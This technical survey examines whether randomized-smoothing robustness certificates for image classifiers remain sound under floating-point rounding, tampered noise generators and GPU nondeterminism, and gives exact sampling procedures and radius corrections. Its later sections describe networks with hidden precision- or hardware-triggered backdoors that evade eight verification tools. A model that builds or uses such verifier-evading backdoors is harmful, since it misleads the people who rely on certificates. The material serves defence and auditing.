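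Statistical tests can't establish this kind of security, because they check only for particular patterns, and a predictable generator may pass all of them. The usual smoothing code doesn't use a secure generator, and Voráček and Hein didn't use one in their timing experiments either. They assumed that PyTorch's random integers were independent. Operating systems provide secure random bits, for example through the file /dev/urandom, which Saad and Lee used for their speed tests.

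### What a tampered generator can do

Secure random bits don't help if the code that turns them into Gaussian noise is wrong or malicious. Dahiya and colleagues tested how much damage an attacker could do by controlling only the source of noise. They cite a precedent in cryptography, where the US National Security Agency put a backdoor in a standard random number generator.

They certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with a network from Cohen and colleagues, using σ = 0.25, α = 0.001 and 10,000 noisy copies per image. They then tampered with NumPy's generator in several ways, certified the images again, and compared the new radius with the original wherever the predicted class was the same. Some of the changes made the noise lopsided, and others concentrated it near zero. Noise closer to zero disturbs an image less, so the leading class tends to get more votes.

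The table compares the version with the largest effect and the two that were hardest to detect. The frequency test checks whether a stream of bits contains about as many ones as zeros. It is one of 15 tests in a suite from NIST, the US standards institute. Under NIST's criteria, a good generator should pass at least 980 times out of 1,000. The Shapiro–Wilk test checks whether a sample looks Gaussian, and a p-value below 0.01 counts as a failure.

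| Noise | Largest increase in radius | Radii increased by at least half | Correct predictions kept | Frequency tests passed, of 1,000 | Shapiro–Wilk p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untampered | – | – | 374 of 374 | 991 | 0.20 |
| Strongly lopsided | 81 times | 28% | 287 of 374 | 0 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Slightly lopsided | 18 times | 9% | 363 of 374 | 299 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Slightly concentrated | 6 times | 7% | 369 of 374 | 309 | 0.045 |

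The image whose radius grew by a factor of 81 must have had an original radius below 0.01, because with 10,000 copies and σ = 0.25, no certificate can exceed a radius of about 0.80. The classifier also lost almost a quarter of its correct predictions under this tampering, which an attentive user would notice. The subtler versions are more worrying because they barely changed the accuracy but still increased some radii enough to matter. Dahiya and colleagues cite an earlier ImageNet experiment by Cohen and colleagues, in which an attack succeeded 17% of the time at 1.5 times the certified radius and 53% at twice the radius.

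Dahiya and colleagues emphasize that the NIST tests miss their attacks at default settings, which is true for short streams. NIST allows the frequency test on as few as 100 bits, but the two subtle versions of the attack failed clearly only on streams of more than 100,000 bits. The table's results come from streams of a million bits, in which the tests detected every version. The Shapiro–Wilk results come from a single sample of 5,000 Gaussian values, and the slightly concentrated noise passed.

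In a larger comparison of six tests for Gaussian noise, all the tampered versions clearly failed all six once the samples reached 100,000 values, but the untampered generator also failed one at that size. Dahiya and colleagues recommend testing both the bits and the Gaussian values, with several tests and about 100,000 values. This is a sensible check for tampering, and it needs few values compared with the billions in an ImageNet certificate. It can't show that a sampler is accurate enough for a sound certificate, because these tests don't check for gaps in the last digits.

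### Samplers with a known distribution

Samplers also have ordinary bugs. Saad and Lee found about 90 user reports of problems with the samplers in NumPy, SciPy and PyTorch, nearly all related to numerical error. According to one report, PyTorch's Gaussian sampler sometimes returned "not a number" on Apple's GPUs. Even when a sampler works as intended, its exact distribution is usually unknown. Computing it would require checking every combination of inputs, which is infeasible for a method like Box–Muller that uses two or more uniform numbers.

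Saad and Lee instead start from the distribution. The user supplies a program that computes a cumulative distribution function, the probability that a draw is at most x, for every x in the chosen number format. Their method builds a sampler that follows this function exactly, including its rounding errors.

The sampler determines its output one bit at a time. At each step it evaluates the function at the midpoint of the remaining range to get the probabilities of the two halves. It then uses random bits to choose between them. It computes these probabilities by subtraction in integer arithmetic, which adds no rounding error. Saad and Lee prove that the sampler is exact and that no exact sampler for the same distribution uses fewer random bits on average. A Gaussian value takes about 25 bits, compared with 163 for the GNU Scientific Library.

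The tails are also much longer. In single precision, sampling with the distribution function alone gives Gaussian values from −14.17 to 5.42. The upper limit is closer to zero because single-precision probabilities are much coarser near 1 than near 0. Saad and Lee extend the range to −14.17 to 14.17 by using a second function for the upper half, which gives the probability that a value exceeds x.

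Their sampler was slower than the GNU library, producing about 233,000 Gaussian values a second compared with 755,000. At these rates, generating fresh noise for one ImageNet certificate would take about 18 hours instead of five and a half.

For smoothing, such a sampler would remove uncertainty about the noise distribution. An auditor could compute the exact probability of any noise value and compare it with the Gaussian probability. But the sampler reproduces whatever function the user supplies, including any errors in it, and it still needs fair random bits. More importantly, it doesn't fix the addition of noise to the input, so F_a would still get its false certificate.

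The same approach is much more useful if the program samples the noisy pixel directly, already rounded to a fixed grid of a few thousand values. Voráček and Hein's sound procedure does this with a table of integer thresholds.

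## Sampling the noisy image exactly

A sound procedure must fix both the addition of noise, which leaks the original pixel value, and the Gaussian sampler, whose exact distribution is unknown. Voráček and Hein replace both with a single step that draws the noisy pixel directly. They first considered two simpler repairs that keep the usual sampling code, but neither is enough.

### Two partial repairs

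One repair treats rounding as a small attack on each noisy copy. Single-precision rounding can move a coordinate by about 10⁻⁸, so the issuer would count a vote for class A only after proving that F returns A everywhere within that distance of the noisy image. Such a proof needs a limit on how quickly F can change, and the limits for deep networks, 10³⁰ to 10¹³⁰, are so large that the proof fails for every copy. Methods that track the range of possible outputs through the network could in principle do better, but they don't scale to networks of this size, which is why people use smoothing.

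The other repair rounds the noisy image to a much coarser grid before F sees it. If the grid spacing is about 10⁻² and the error is about 10⁻⁸, the error can change the rounded value only when a coordinate lands very close to a boundary between two grid points. This happens with a probability of about 10⁻⁶ per coordinate. The chance that no coordinate is in doubt is then

(1 − 10⁻⁶)³⁰⁷² ≈ 0.997 for a CIFAR-10 image and (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ ≈ 0.86 for an ImageNet image.

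The issuer can count every doubtful copy as a vote against class A. This is safe with respect to the addition, but it greatly reduces the radius for large images. Even if F returned A on every copy, only about 86% of the ImageNet votes would count for A, and the largest radius would fall from 3.81σ to about 1.07σ. For CIFAR-10, the largest radius would be about 2.7σ. In half precision, where errors are around 10⁻⁴, almost every copy would be doubtful.

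Coarse rounding also doesn't replace the sampler. The calculation assumes that the noise was Gaussian before the addition introduced rounding errors, but the issuer has no proof that a library's implementation of Box–Muller or Ziggurat produces Gaussian noise.

### Putting the quantizer inside the classifier

The sound procedure keeps the coarse rounding and drops the Gaussian sampler. It's easiest to describe with pixel values as integers from 0 to 255, so σ = 0.25 on the usual 0–1 scale becomes σ = 63.75.

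The quantizer g_k rounds each coordinate of the noisy image to the nearest integer and clips the result to the range from −k to k + 255. Voráček and Hein apply g_k before F and certify the combination F∘g_k. The theorem holds for every base classifier, including F∘g_k. The radius needs no correction, because g_k acts after the noise is added and the radius is still a distance between unrounded inputs.

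They usually take k = 1,530, or six times the full pixel range. Even with σ = 1 (255 levels), a pixel would need noise of at least six standard deviations to reach the edge. No choice of k can make a certificate false, but a small k would clip many values and might make F less accurate. Rounding moves a coordinate by at most half a level, or about 0.002 on the 0–1 scale, which is tiny compared with the noise.

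F now receives only integers, so the computer doesn't need the Gaussian value that came before the rounding. It only needs to produce each integer with the right probability. If t is the noisy version of a pixel with value x, then for every integer a strictly between the two ends of the range,

P(t = a) = Φ((a + ½ − x)/σ) − Φ((a − ½ − x)/σ).

The two end values collect the tails:

P(t = −k) = Φ((−k + ½ − x)/σ),
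P(t = k + 255) = 1 − Φ((k + 254½ − x)/σ).

This is the discretized normal distribution. The discrete Gaussian, which some integer-only methods use, gives slightly different probabilities. For a pixel value of 200 and σ = 63.75, the noisy pixel equals 200 with probability about 0.63% and 282 with probability about 0.27%. The coordinates remain independent because the Gaussian noise was independent and g_k acts on each coordinate separately.

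Smoothing F∘g_k with exact Gaussian noise and smoothing F with the discretized normal distribution therefore give the same smoothed classifier. The theorem requires the first procedure, but a computer can carry out the second instead.

This also removes the obstacle that made a correction for "nearly Gaussian" noise impossible. The discretized normal distribution covers only finitely many points, so a computer can sample from a distribution extremely close to it in total variation distance, which it can never do with a Gaussian. Every original pixel value can produce the same set of noisy values, so no noisy value can rule out an original one.

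### One noise distribution for every pixel value

The probabilities depend on x, so there seem to be 256 distributions to prepare. Proposition 5.1 in the paper reduces them to one. If t′ is the discretized noise for a pixel value of 0, with a range wide enough for every case, then the noisy version of a pixel x is

t = max{−k, min{k + 255, x + t′}}.

This works because x is an integer, so rounding x + ε gives the same result as rounding ε and then adding x. In the formula for the probabilities, replacing a by a − x shifts the interval of integration without changing its area. The range of t′ must extend 255 levels lower than the range of t, because a pixel of 255 reaches −1,530 only with noise of −1,785.

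Adding noise centered on zero to the input, which Haney and colleagues warn against in differential privacy, is safe here because both numbers are integers and their sum is exact. The program has to add them before converting to the 0–1 scale. In both single and double precision, subtracting the stored value of 127/255 from the stored value of 128/255 gives a number slightly different from the stored value of 1/255. If the program added fractions, a pixel of 128 with noise −127 and a pixel of 0 with noise 1 would therefore reach F as different numbers, which would leak information about x. Dividing the integer sum by 255 still involves rounding, but the same sum always gives the same result, so the rounding reveals nothing about x.

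The shift also requires the input and the quantizer to use matching grids. Rounding to multiples of 1/256 when the input uses multiples of 1/255 would require 256 times as many probabilities, according to Voráček and Hein, because almost every pixel value would sit at a different position relative to the grid. A grid twice as fine would only double the number. Inputs that aren't on a grid need a different treatment, which either takes longer or reduces the certified radius.

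### From random bits to a noisy pixel

The program draws t′ by inversion, using a table of thresholds in place of the function Φ⁻¹. For each possible noise value j except the largest, the threshold is

T_j = 2⁶⁴ · Φ((j + ½)/σ).

With k = 1,530, the noise runs from −1,785 to 1,785 and there are 3,570 thresholds. The program computes the thresholds once for each σ. For each coordinate, it draws a uniform integer u from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1 and returns the smallest j whose threshold is greater than u. If no threshold is greater than u, it returns 1,785.

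Take a pixel with the value 200 and σ = 0.25. Suppose the random integer is u = 16,602,069,666,338,596,454, which is 0.9 of the way through the range. The two thresholds around it are

T₈₁ ≈ 0.89945 × 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.6592 × 10¹⁹,
T₈₂ ≈ 0.90219 × 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.6642 × 10¹⁹.

The draw lies between them, so the noise is 82 and the noisy pixel is 282. This is inside the permitted range, so it isn't clipped, and F receives 282/255 ≈ 1.106. With the same draw, a pixel of 0 would become 82 and a pixel of 255 would become 337.

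The thresholds are almost never integers, so a few draws are ambiguous. We can think of u as the integer part of a uniform real number between 0 and 2⁶⁴. If a threshold falls between u and u + 1, the real number could be on either side of it, so u doesn't determine the noise. The ambiguous draws are the thresholds rounded down, so the program stores them and checks whether u is one of them.

The far tails need no special treatment because the program marks the draws that could produce them as ambiguous. At σ = 0.25, the thresholds beyond about 9.1 standard deviations all lie within 1 of either 0 or 2⁶⁴, so noise that large can only come from the smallest or largest possible draw. An ordinary sampler never produces noise in the far tails and does not record the omission.

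Rounding the thresholds down correctly requires more than double precision. Double-precision numbers between ½ and 1 are 2⁻⁵³ apart, so after multiplication by 2⁶⁴ they are 2,048 apart. A table computed in double precision would usually mark the wrong draws. Voráček and Hein used SymPy, a Python library that can compute to any number of digits. Haney and colleagues used Arb, a library for ball arithmetic, which is safer because it returns an interval guaranteed to contain the exact answer. If the interval for a threshold contains no integer, the rounded value is certain. If it does contain one, the program can repeat the calculation with more digits. If the interval still contains an integer, this does no harm as long as the program treats the draws on both sides of that integer as ambiguous.

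### Why the certificate is sound

Each ambiguous coordinate spoils one noisy copy. The program gives such a copy no vote for class A, but still includes it in the total n. With this rule, the proof takes five steps:

1. F∘g_k is a base classifier. If it returns A with probability at least p under exact Gaussian noise around x, its smoothed version returns A everywhere within a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p).
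2. The probability that F∘g_k returns A under Gaussian noise equals the probability that F returns A on an image drawn from the discretized normal distribution.
3. Imagine that the program drew uniform real numbers between 0 and 2⁶⁴ and compared them with the exact thresholds. It would then sample this distribution exactly. The integers it really draws are the integer parts of such numbers, so each copy is either identical to the exact one or marked as ambiguous.
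4. Ambiguous copies never count for A, so the program's count for A is never higher than the count from the exact samples.
5. The Clopper–Pearson bound rises with the count. The program's bound is therefore never higher than the bound from the exact samples, which exceeds the true probability with probability at most α.

The failure probability is still α, and neither the sampler nor the addition increases it. The proof assumes fair random bits, a base classifier that always gives the same output for the same noisy image, and a bound and radius that the program hasn't rounded up.

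Step 4 would fail if the program discarded ambiguous copies and drew replacements, because a replacement might vote for A where the exact copy would not. A sound alternative is to draw more bits. Haney and colleagues call their version of this interval refining, which narrows the interval containing the uniform number until every point in it gives the same output. They drew 63 bits at a time for Laplace noise rounded to double precision. Of 20 million samples, about 2% needed a second round and none needed a third. A grid of a few thousand values would need a second round far less often.

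It's also possible to bound the chance of ever meeting an ambiguous draw. With n random bits per coordinate (here n counts bits, not noisy copies) and fewer than 2¹² thresholds, the chance is at most 2^(12−n) for each coordinate. Certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 copies takes 150,528 × 100,000 draws, which is less than 2³⁴. Adding up the chances gives at most

2³⁴ × 2^(12−n) = 2^(46−n).

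For n = 64 this is 2⁻¹⁸, or about 0.000004. An issuer who didn't check for ambiguous draws could add this to α, raising it from 0.001 to 0.001004. But checking takes little computation and keeps the guarantee exactly at α.

The table shows what happens with fewer bits, assuming that the thresholds are still exact.

| Random bits per coordinate | Chance that one coordinate is ambiguous, at most | Expected ambiguous copies among 100,000 ImageNet copies, at most |
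|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2⁻²⁰ | about 14,000 |
| 53 | 2⁻⁴¹ | 0.007 |
| 64 | 2⁻⁵² | 0.000003 |

With 32 bits, the procedure would still be sound, but it could lose as many votes as the coarse-rounding repair. With 53 bits, it would lose almost none. However, an issuer who used 53 bits without checking for ambiguous draws would have to add as much as 0.007 to α, seven times its usual value.

The issuer could use Saad and Lee's automatic method instead of the threshold comparison. It would need far fewer random bits, since the discretized noise at σ = 0.25 contains only about eight bits of information per coordinate. But it samples exactly from the probabilities in the table, including their rounding errors, and it doesn't mark the draws that these errors affect. The issuer would have to bound the errors and add that bound to α.

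### The counterexamples under the sound procedure

F_a is a one-line check of whether a number stays the same after subtracting and then adding a = 210/255. Standard smoothing certified a radius of at least 1.26 for F_a, but the class changes at the pixel value 0, only 0.82 from the input.

Under the sound procedure, F_a receives only grid values such as 282/255. Whether a value passes no longer depends on which pixel it came from. Many values fail, including some that are likely noisy versions of a. Voráček and Hein report that the procedure certifies a radius of only 0.6, too small to reach the pixel value 0. With σ = 0.5, this radius corresponds to a lower bound of about 0.885 on the vote share at a. The theorem then guarantees class 1 only about 33% of the votes at 0, so a different class there does not contradict it.

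The same repair works for M, the CIFAR-10 classifier with 1,000 false certificates. Voráček and Hein found that the perturbation that fooled M on every image no longer falls inside the certified balls. The proof already rules out such failures, so these results are mainly a check on the implementation.

### What has to match at deployment

The certificate covers only the smoothed version of F∘g_k, not a system that runs F on ordinary Gaussian noise without the quantizer. For most trained networks, the two classifiers probably agree on nearly every image, but for M they don't. A vendor could obtain a sound certificate for the quantized version of a classifier and then deploy the unquantized one.

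The deployed system must therefore use the same F, σ, k and grid as the certification, and draw its noisy images in the same way. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) raises a related concern about methods that adapt the noise to each input. The guarantee relates the prediction at x to the prediction at x + δ, and it may fail if the two points receive different noise distributions. If an issuer chooses σ separately for each image when certifying, the deployed system can't look up the right σ for an altered image, because it can't identify the original. The simple solution is to use a single σ for all inputs.

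Drawing the noise from a library sampler and rounding the noisy image with the same g_k isn't equivalent either. This is the coarse-rounding repair again, which leaves the noise distribution unknown and doesn't count the doubtful coordinates. The deployed vote can use the threshold table instead. With 100 noisy copies of an ImageNet image, the chance of an ambiguous draw is at most about 3 in a billion, and the system can abstain if one occurs.

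A certificate should state these choices. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) argues this for audio, where one system may add noise to the waveform and another to features computed from it. Both certificates can be valid, but one radius applies to the waveform and the other to the features. The paper recommends reporting what object the certificate covers, where the perturbation enters, and any transformation after the noise. For images, the quantizer is such a transformation, so the certificate should state the quantizer's grid and k along with σ, and whether the radius refers to the image before or after resizing.

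### When the same noise can serve many images

Drawing fresh noise for every image makes the sound procedure noticeably slower. Voráček and Hein therefore draw one set of 100,000 noise arrays and use it for the whole test set. The shift property makes this possible, because the noise around 0 doesn't depend on the image.

Each certificate remains valid. The noise for any one image consists of independent draws from the right distribution, so the chance of a false certificate is at most α. Only the independence between images is lost. The limit on the average number of false certificates stays the same, but false certificates may occur together, because one unlucky set of noise can inflate the vote for many similar images at once.

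The argument requires that nobody chose the images or F after seeing the noise. Someone with access to the stored noise could search for images on which it overstates the vote, and submit only those. The allowance of one false certificate in 1,000 would then no longer apply. A researcher can cause the same problem unintentionally by certifying twenty versions of a network with the same noise and reporting the best one, because the choice of F then depends on the noise. Drawing new noise for the final version fixes this.

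CERTIFY still needs separate noise for its two batches, so an issuer who reuses noise should store 100,100 arrays, 100 for the first batch and 100,000 for the second.

Reusing noise is much riskier in a deployed system, where an attacker chooses the input. With a fixed set of noise, the system always gives the same answer to the same image, so the attacker can try many altered images until the vote on one happens to be wrong, then submit that image again whenever it's useful. Fresh noise for each prediction prevents the attacker from reusing such a result, and it adds less computation than in certification because deployment needs far fewer noisy copies.

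### Errors in the printed algorithm

The paper's pseudocode contains several slips, so anyone implementing the procedure from it should compare it with the code that Voráček and Hein released. The pseudocode expresses k in units of the full pixel range, so k = 6 there means 1,530 levels.

- The array of thresholds should start at noise value −255(k + 1). The position of noise value j is therefore j + 255(k + 1), but the pseudocode uses three different offsets, none of them correct. The one for writing the array gives negative positions.
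- The pseudocode stores the result of the first noise draw for each k and σ. Read literally, this would give every noisy copy the same noise. The workshop version also stores results by the number of the copy, which avoids this, but the second batch in CERTIFY then reuses the noise from the first.
- It adds the noise to the pixel as fractions of 255. In floating-point arithmetic this would bring back the leak, so the program should add integers.

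The workshop version by Voráček and Hein also includes a small example with 8-bit draws, five pixel levels and σ = 4 levels. The first threshold is about 21.65, which the example rounds up, marking the draw 22 as ambiguous. The thresholds should be rounded down because the draws start at 0, so the ambiguous draw is 21. With 64 bits the difference is far too small to notice in any experiment, but step 3 of the proof depends on the direction of rounding.

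The small example is a good test of an implementation because a program can run through all 256 possible draws. The noise values should come out in order from −6 to 6, and exactly twelve draws should be ambiguous: 21, 33, 48, 68, 90, 115, 140, 165, 187, 207, 222 and 234.

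## Rounding inside the base classifier

The sound procedure gives the network noisy images with exactly the right probabilities, but the network still rounds. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, performs about four billion multiplications and additions on each ImageNet picture, and most of them involve rounding. This rounding can't make a smoothing certificate false as long as the network acts as one fixed function, but on a GPU the same input doesn't always produce the same output.

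### Why rounding in the network is harmless

The theorem holds for any function F from images to classes, including a program that rounds its intermediate results. CERTIFY counts the classes this program returns for noisy images, so the certificate applies to the smoothed version of the program. The certificate might be false for the slightly different network that the same weights would define in exact arithmetic, but nobody deploys that network.

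If rounding makes the program erratic, class A gets fewer votes and the radius shrinks, but the certificate remains true. This also holds for half precision and 8-bit weights.

Rounding in the addition step was dangerous because it depended on the original pixel value, so the noisy image carried traces of that value. Rounding inside the network depends only on the noisy image, so F returns the same class whenever two original images lead to the same noisy image.

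The theorem also covers a random F if each call draws fresh randomness, so it applies to a network that switches off a new random selection of its units on every run.

### Lipschitz certificates lack this protection

A Lipschitz certificate uses a bound L on how much the top class's lead in score over any other class can shrink per unit of distance between inputs. If the lead is at least m at a given input and m > Lε, the predicted class can't change within a distance ε of that input. This calculation assumes exact arithmetic. No finite L is valid for the floating-point network, because rounding can leave a gap between two outputs that doesn't shrink as the inputs get closer together.

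In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a Lipschitz-based certifier that used exact arithmetic and had a formal proof of correctness. For each of three small image classifiers, a search quickly found 30 false certificates, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, Murray found none for ordinary test images.

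Murray then altered the weights so that the networks add a constant of a million or more to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtract its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and L stays the same. But single-precision numbers near a million are about 0.06 apart, so adding the constant causes large rounding errors in the small signal. The networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, and Murray found false certificates at the usual radii for 24 MNIST images, 204 Fashion-MNIST images and 370 CIFAR-10 images (7.9% of all certified CIFAR-10 images).

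Voráček and Hein expected rounding errors in Lipschitz networks to be very small and easy to track. Murray's results support this for normally trained networks, but the altered networks show that whether it holds depends on the weights. Murray's repair subtracts from the margin a bound on the rounding error that must hold at every point in the ball. Even with the tightest version of the bound, the share of test images that were both correct and certified fell from 35.95% to 27.52% for the CIFAR-10 network in single precision.

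Smoothing doesn't need a bound on the base classifier's rounding error. If someone smoothed one of Murray's altered networks, the votes would be the outputs of the single-precision program, including any effects of rounding.

### What F must not depend on

The theorem requires F's answer to depend only on the noisy image, apart from any fresh randomness. Ordinary software can violate this in several ways:

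- The answer can depend on earlier calls. Some libraries try out several versions of a GPU routine (a "kernel") on the first calls and keep the fastest. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, repeated such a search on one GPU and got a different choice for one of nine matrix shapes.
- The answer can depend on the other images in the batch. Batch normalization, a common type of layer, rescales each image using averages over the whole batch if someone leaves it in training mode. An 8-bit network can have the same problem if it sets its number scale from the largest value in the batch.
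- The answer can depend on the size of the batch. GPU libraries split long sums among many processors, and the best way to split them depends on how many images arrive together. *CoRun* (2026) describes how a change in batch size changes the order of the additions, and with it the rounding.

Dependence on the other images in the batch is the most serious of these problems, because it means the votes are not independent. An extreme example is a classifier that gives every image in a batch the label of the first one. With 100,000 copies in batches of 1,000, CERTIFY would collect only 100 independent votes. If the true probability of class A is 0.95, all 100 go to A with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006, six times the usual α. CERTIFY would then certify a radius of 3.81σ, although the theorem supports only 1.645σ.

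Dependence on batch size is easier to control. *LLM-42* (2026) uses "position invariance" to mean that a routine's result for an item doesn't depend on the item's place in a batch of fixed size. Many common GPU routines have this property. If every layer has it, fixing the batch size makes the classifier a single fixed function, which CERTIFY can use safely.

Every batch must then be the same size. With batches of 384, the last batch of a 100,000-copy run contains only 160 copies, and the classifier may compute a different function on it. The issuer can pad that batch with dummy images and ignore their labels. A similar mismatch arises at deployment if the issuer certifies in batches of 1,000 but the deployed system votes with a single batch of 100. Certifying in batches of 100 avoids this.

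Results can also change between identical runs when processors add their partial sums in whatever order they finish. According to *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), this is uncommon during inference with modern language models. An issuer can test for it by running the same batch twice, although identical results don't prove that every later run will match.

### How often the answers change

Different GPUs usually give slightly different numerical results for the same computation. Cooper and colleagues ran seven single-precision matrix multiplications on three NVIDIA GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100, using NVIDIA's standard library. None gave bit-identical results on all three. Where the results from two GPUs differed, 88–99% of the output numbers were different, but by at most about five millionths of the output's scale.

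Differences this small rarely change the class. The table shows how often they did in three sets of experiments. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, compared four ImageNet classifiers with the same networks in other formats and on other software. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, tested a small language model, whose decisions are choices of the next word or word fragment. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026) compared a GPU with a CPU on altered inputs that had already changed the classifier's answer.

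| Change | Type of model | Decisions compared | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 32 instead of 1, single precision, on a CPU | Image | 7,854 per network | 0 |
| GPU instead of CPU, single precision | Image | 7,854 per network | 0 |
| CPU instead of GPU | Speech | 25,820 | 26 (0.10%) |
| Batch of 32 instead of 1, single precision | Language | 32,640 | 0 |
| Batch of 32 instead of 1, half precision | Language | 32,640 | 45 (0.14%) |
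| Batch of 32 instead of 1, bfloat16 | Language | 32,640 | 320 (0.98%) |
| Half precision instead of single | Image | 7,854 per network | 10–26 (0.13–0.33%) |
| 8-bit instead of single precision, accuracy within one point | Image | 7,854 per network | 2.4–4.1% |

Bfloat16 is a 16-bit format that stores only 7 significand bits, compared with 10 in half precision. Users can also run a classifier in TF32 without noticing. Cooper and colleagues warn that recent NVIDIA GPUs typically run "single-precision" matrix multiplications in TF32, which rounds the inputs to 10 significand bits. Rane found that one converter's default settings used TF32, which changed up to 0.11% of the image decisions.

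The effect of batch size is also erratic. In bfloat16, with inputs of 384 tokens, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that a batch of 8 changed the gap between the top two scores in 53.5% of decisions, while a batch of 32 changed it in none. With 512 tokens, no batch size they tried had any effect. Finding no effect at one batch size is therefore weak evidence that other batch sizes have none.

Almost all the changes happen where two classes are nearly tied. In a typical case from Rane's 8-bit tests, the original network gave golden retriever a probability of 0.14 and cocker spaniel 0.12, and the converted network predicted cocker spaniel. Rane used clean photographs. Heavy noise probably produces more near-ties, so these rates may underestimate how often predictions change under smoothing.

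### The certified network and the deployed network

An issuer may certify a network in single precision on a data-center GPU, while the customer runs it in 8-bit form on a phone. These are two different base classifiers, so a certificate for the first doesn't automatically apply to the second.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed how much two such versions can differ. They built networks with a hidden unit that detects how the computer does arithmetic. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while in double precision it gives 1. The network uses this result to switch between normal and wrong answers. One of these networks classified 98.11% of MNIST test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision.

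Other versions detect the order of additions. On a GPU with PyTorch, one correctly classified 98.11% of images in batches of ten, but only 0.11% when the images were given one at a time.

Szász and colleagues then ran eight verification tools on these networks, in ten configurations. Most of the tools are claimed to be sound, and several explicitly account for floating-point errors. All of them missed the backdoor that detects precision and the hardest of the three that detect the order of additions, although this order-detecting backdoor activated in none of the eight environments tested. The tools correctly bounded what the network would compute in exact arithmetic, or in one assumed order of operations, but the deployed program computed something different.

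The tests did not include randomized smoothing. Smoothing would detect these backdoors if the issuer certified in the environment where they activate, because the wrong answers would appear in the votes. If the issuer certified in batches of ten and the customer ran images one at a time, a smoothing certificate would be as misleading as the others.

In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) made networks that classify a chosen image differently on different NVIDIA GPUs. In single precision, this worked in at least about 94% of attempts for every pair of GPUs that didn't produce identical bits. The success rate fell as they targeted more images at once, and the attack was ineffective with more than four. Changing a smoothed prediction this way would be much harder, because the attacker would have to change the classification of a large share of the noisy copies.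 The backdoors from Szász and colleagues could change the vote, because they affect nearly every input.

The safest approach is to certify the program with the hardware, precision and batch size it will use in deployment. When this is impractical, the issuer can measure how often the certified and deployed versions disagree and reduce the certified radius accordingly.

### Correcting the radius for disagreement

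Let F be the certified network and F′ the deployed one. Suppose they disagree on at most a fraction ζ of the noisy copies of x. Whenever F returns A and the two agree, F′ also returns A, so

P(F′ returns A) ≥ P(F returns A) − P(F and F′ disagree) ≥ p − ζ.

The theorem applies to F′ like any other function, so the deployed version has a certified radius of

R′ = σΦ⁻¹(p − ζ),

as long as p − ζ is above 1/2. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, proved this result and built a certification method on it. The issuer has to measure the disagreement only around x itself. Murray's bound has to cover the whole ball, but here the theorem extends the result from x to its neighbours.

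With p = 0.95 and ζ = 0.001, the radius falls from 1.645σ to 1.635σ. It shrinks much more for a unanimous vote, because the radius is very sensitive to p near 1. With p = 0.99993, even ζ = 0.0001 reduces the radius from 3.81σ to about 3.58σ.

The issuer can only estimate ζ by sampling, so ζ needs its own confidence bound. Ugare and colleagues run both networks on the same noisy copies, count the disagreements, and compute a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on ζ that fails with probability at most α_ζ. The certificate for F′ is then false with probability at most α + α_ζ, or 0.002 if both are 0.001. Adding the two failure probabilities doesn't require independence, so the same noise can be used to estimate both p and ζ.

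If m copies produce no disagreement, the bound is 1 − α_ζ^(1/m). The table shows how many copies this takes with α_ζ = 0.001.

| p | ζ | Copies needed, with no disagreement | Radius for F | Radius for F′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0069 | 1,000 | 1.645σ | 1.58σ |
| 0.95 | 0.001 | 6,900 | 1.645σ | 1.635σ |
| 0.99993 | 0.0069 | 1,000 | 3.81σ | 2.46σ |
| 0.99993 | 0.0001 | 69,000 | 3.81σ | 3.58σ |

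The correction is not worthwhile in the last row, because 100,000 copies would be enough to certify F′ directly with a radius of up to 3.81σ. Ugare and colleagues therefore use the correction only when p is below 0.99 for CIFAR-10 or 0.995 for ImageNet. Above these thresholds, they certify the new network from scratch.

One method stores the random seeds and the original network's predictions, so only the new network has to run. For an 8-bit version of a 110-layer network, certifying 500 CIFAR-10 images took 0.71 hours instead of 2.91 for the same average radius. On ImageNet the saving was smaller, from 27.8 to 22.5 hours in one comparison.

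With 1,000 copies per image, the reported average bounds on ζ are about 0.006 to 0.01 for half precision, bfloat16 and 8-bit networks. If there are no disagreements, 1,000 copies give a bound of about 0.007, and one disagreement raises it to 0.009. Most of the reported bound therefore comes from the small sample, and the networks may disagree far less often.

Test-set figures like Rane's can't replace this measurement because they average over many images, while ζ must hold for the noisy copies of the particular image x. The person who prepares F′ must not know the noise in advance, as with any reused noise.

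A busy server may vary its batch size, so several versions of F may be in use at once. If the issuer knows which batch sizes can occur, it can run each noisy copy through every version and count a vote for A only if all of them return A. This rule defines a single fixed function, so the theorem applies. Everywhere inside the resulting radius, all versions agree on A for more than half of the noisy copies, so A keeps its majority whichever version the server uses for each copy. This method needs no estimate of ζ, but certification takes one full set of runs for each version.

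## Computing the confidence bound and the radius safely

After the network classifies the noisy samples, CERTIFY counts those assigned to class A. This count, k, is a whole number and contains no rounding error. CERTIFY then computes the lower bound p from k, and the radius from p. The rounding errors in these two calculations are normally tiny, and an issuer can remove them with almost no extra work. Choosing the wrong formula for the bound is a bigger risk.

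### The bound as a root and as a quantile

The probability of getting k or more votes rises with the true vote share. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound is the share p at which this probability is exactly α:

P(Binomial(n, p) ≥ k) = Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = α.

When the vote is unanimous, the equation reduces to pⁿ = α. For almost every other count there is no simple formula, so the computer has to search for p.

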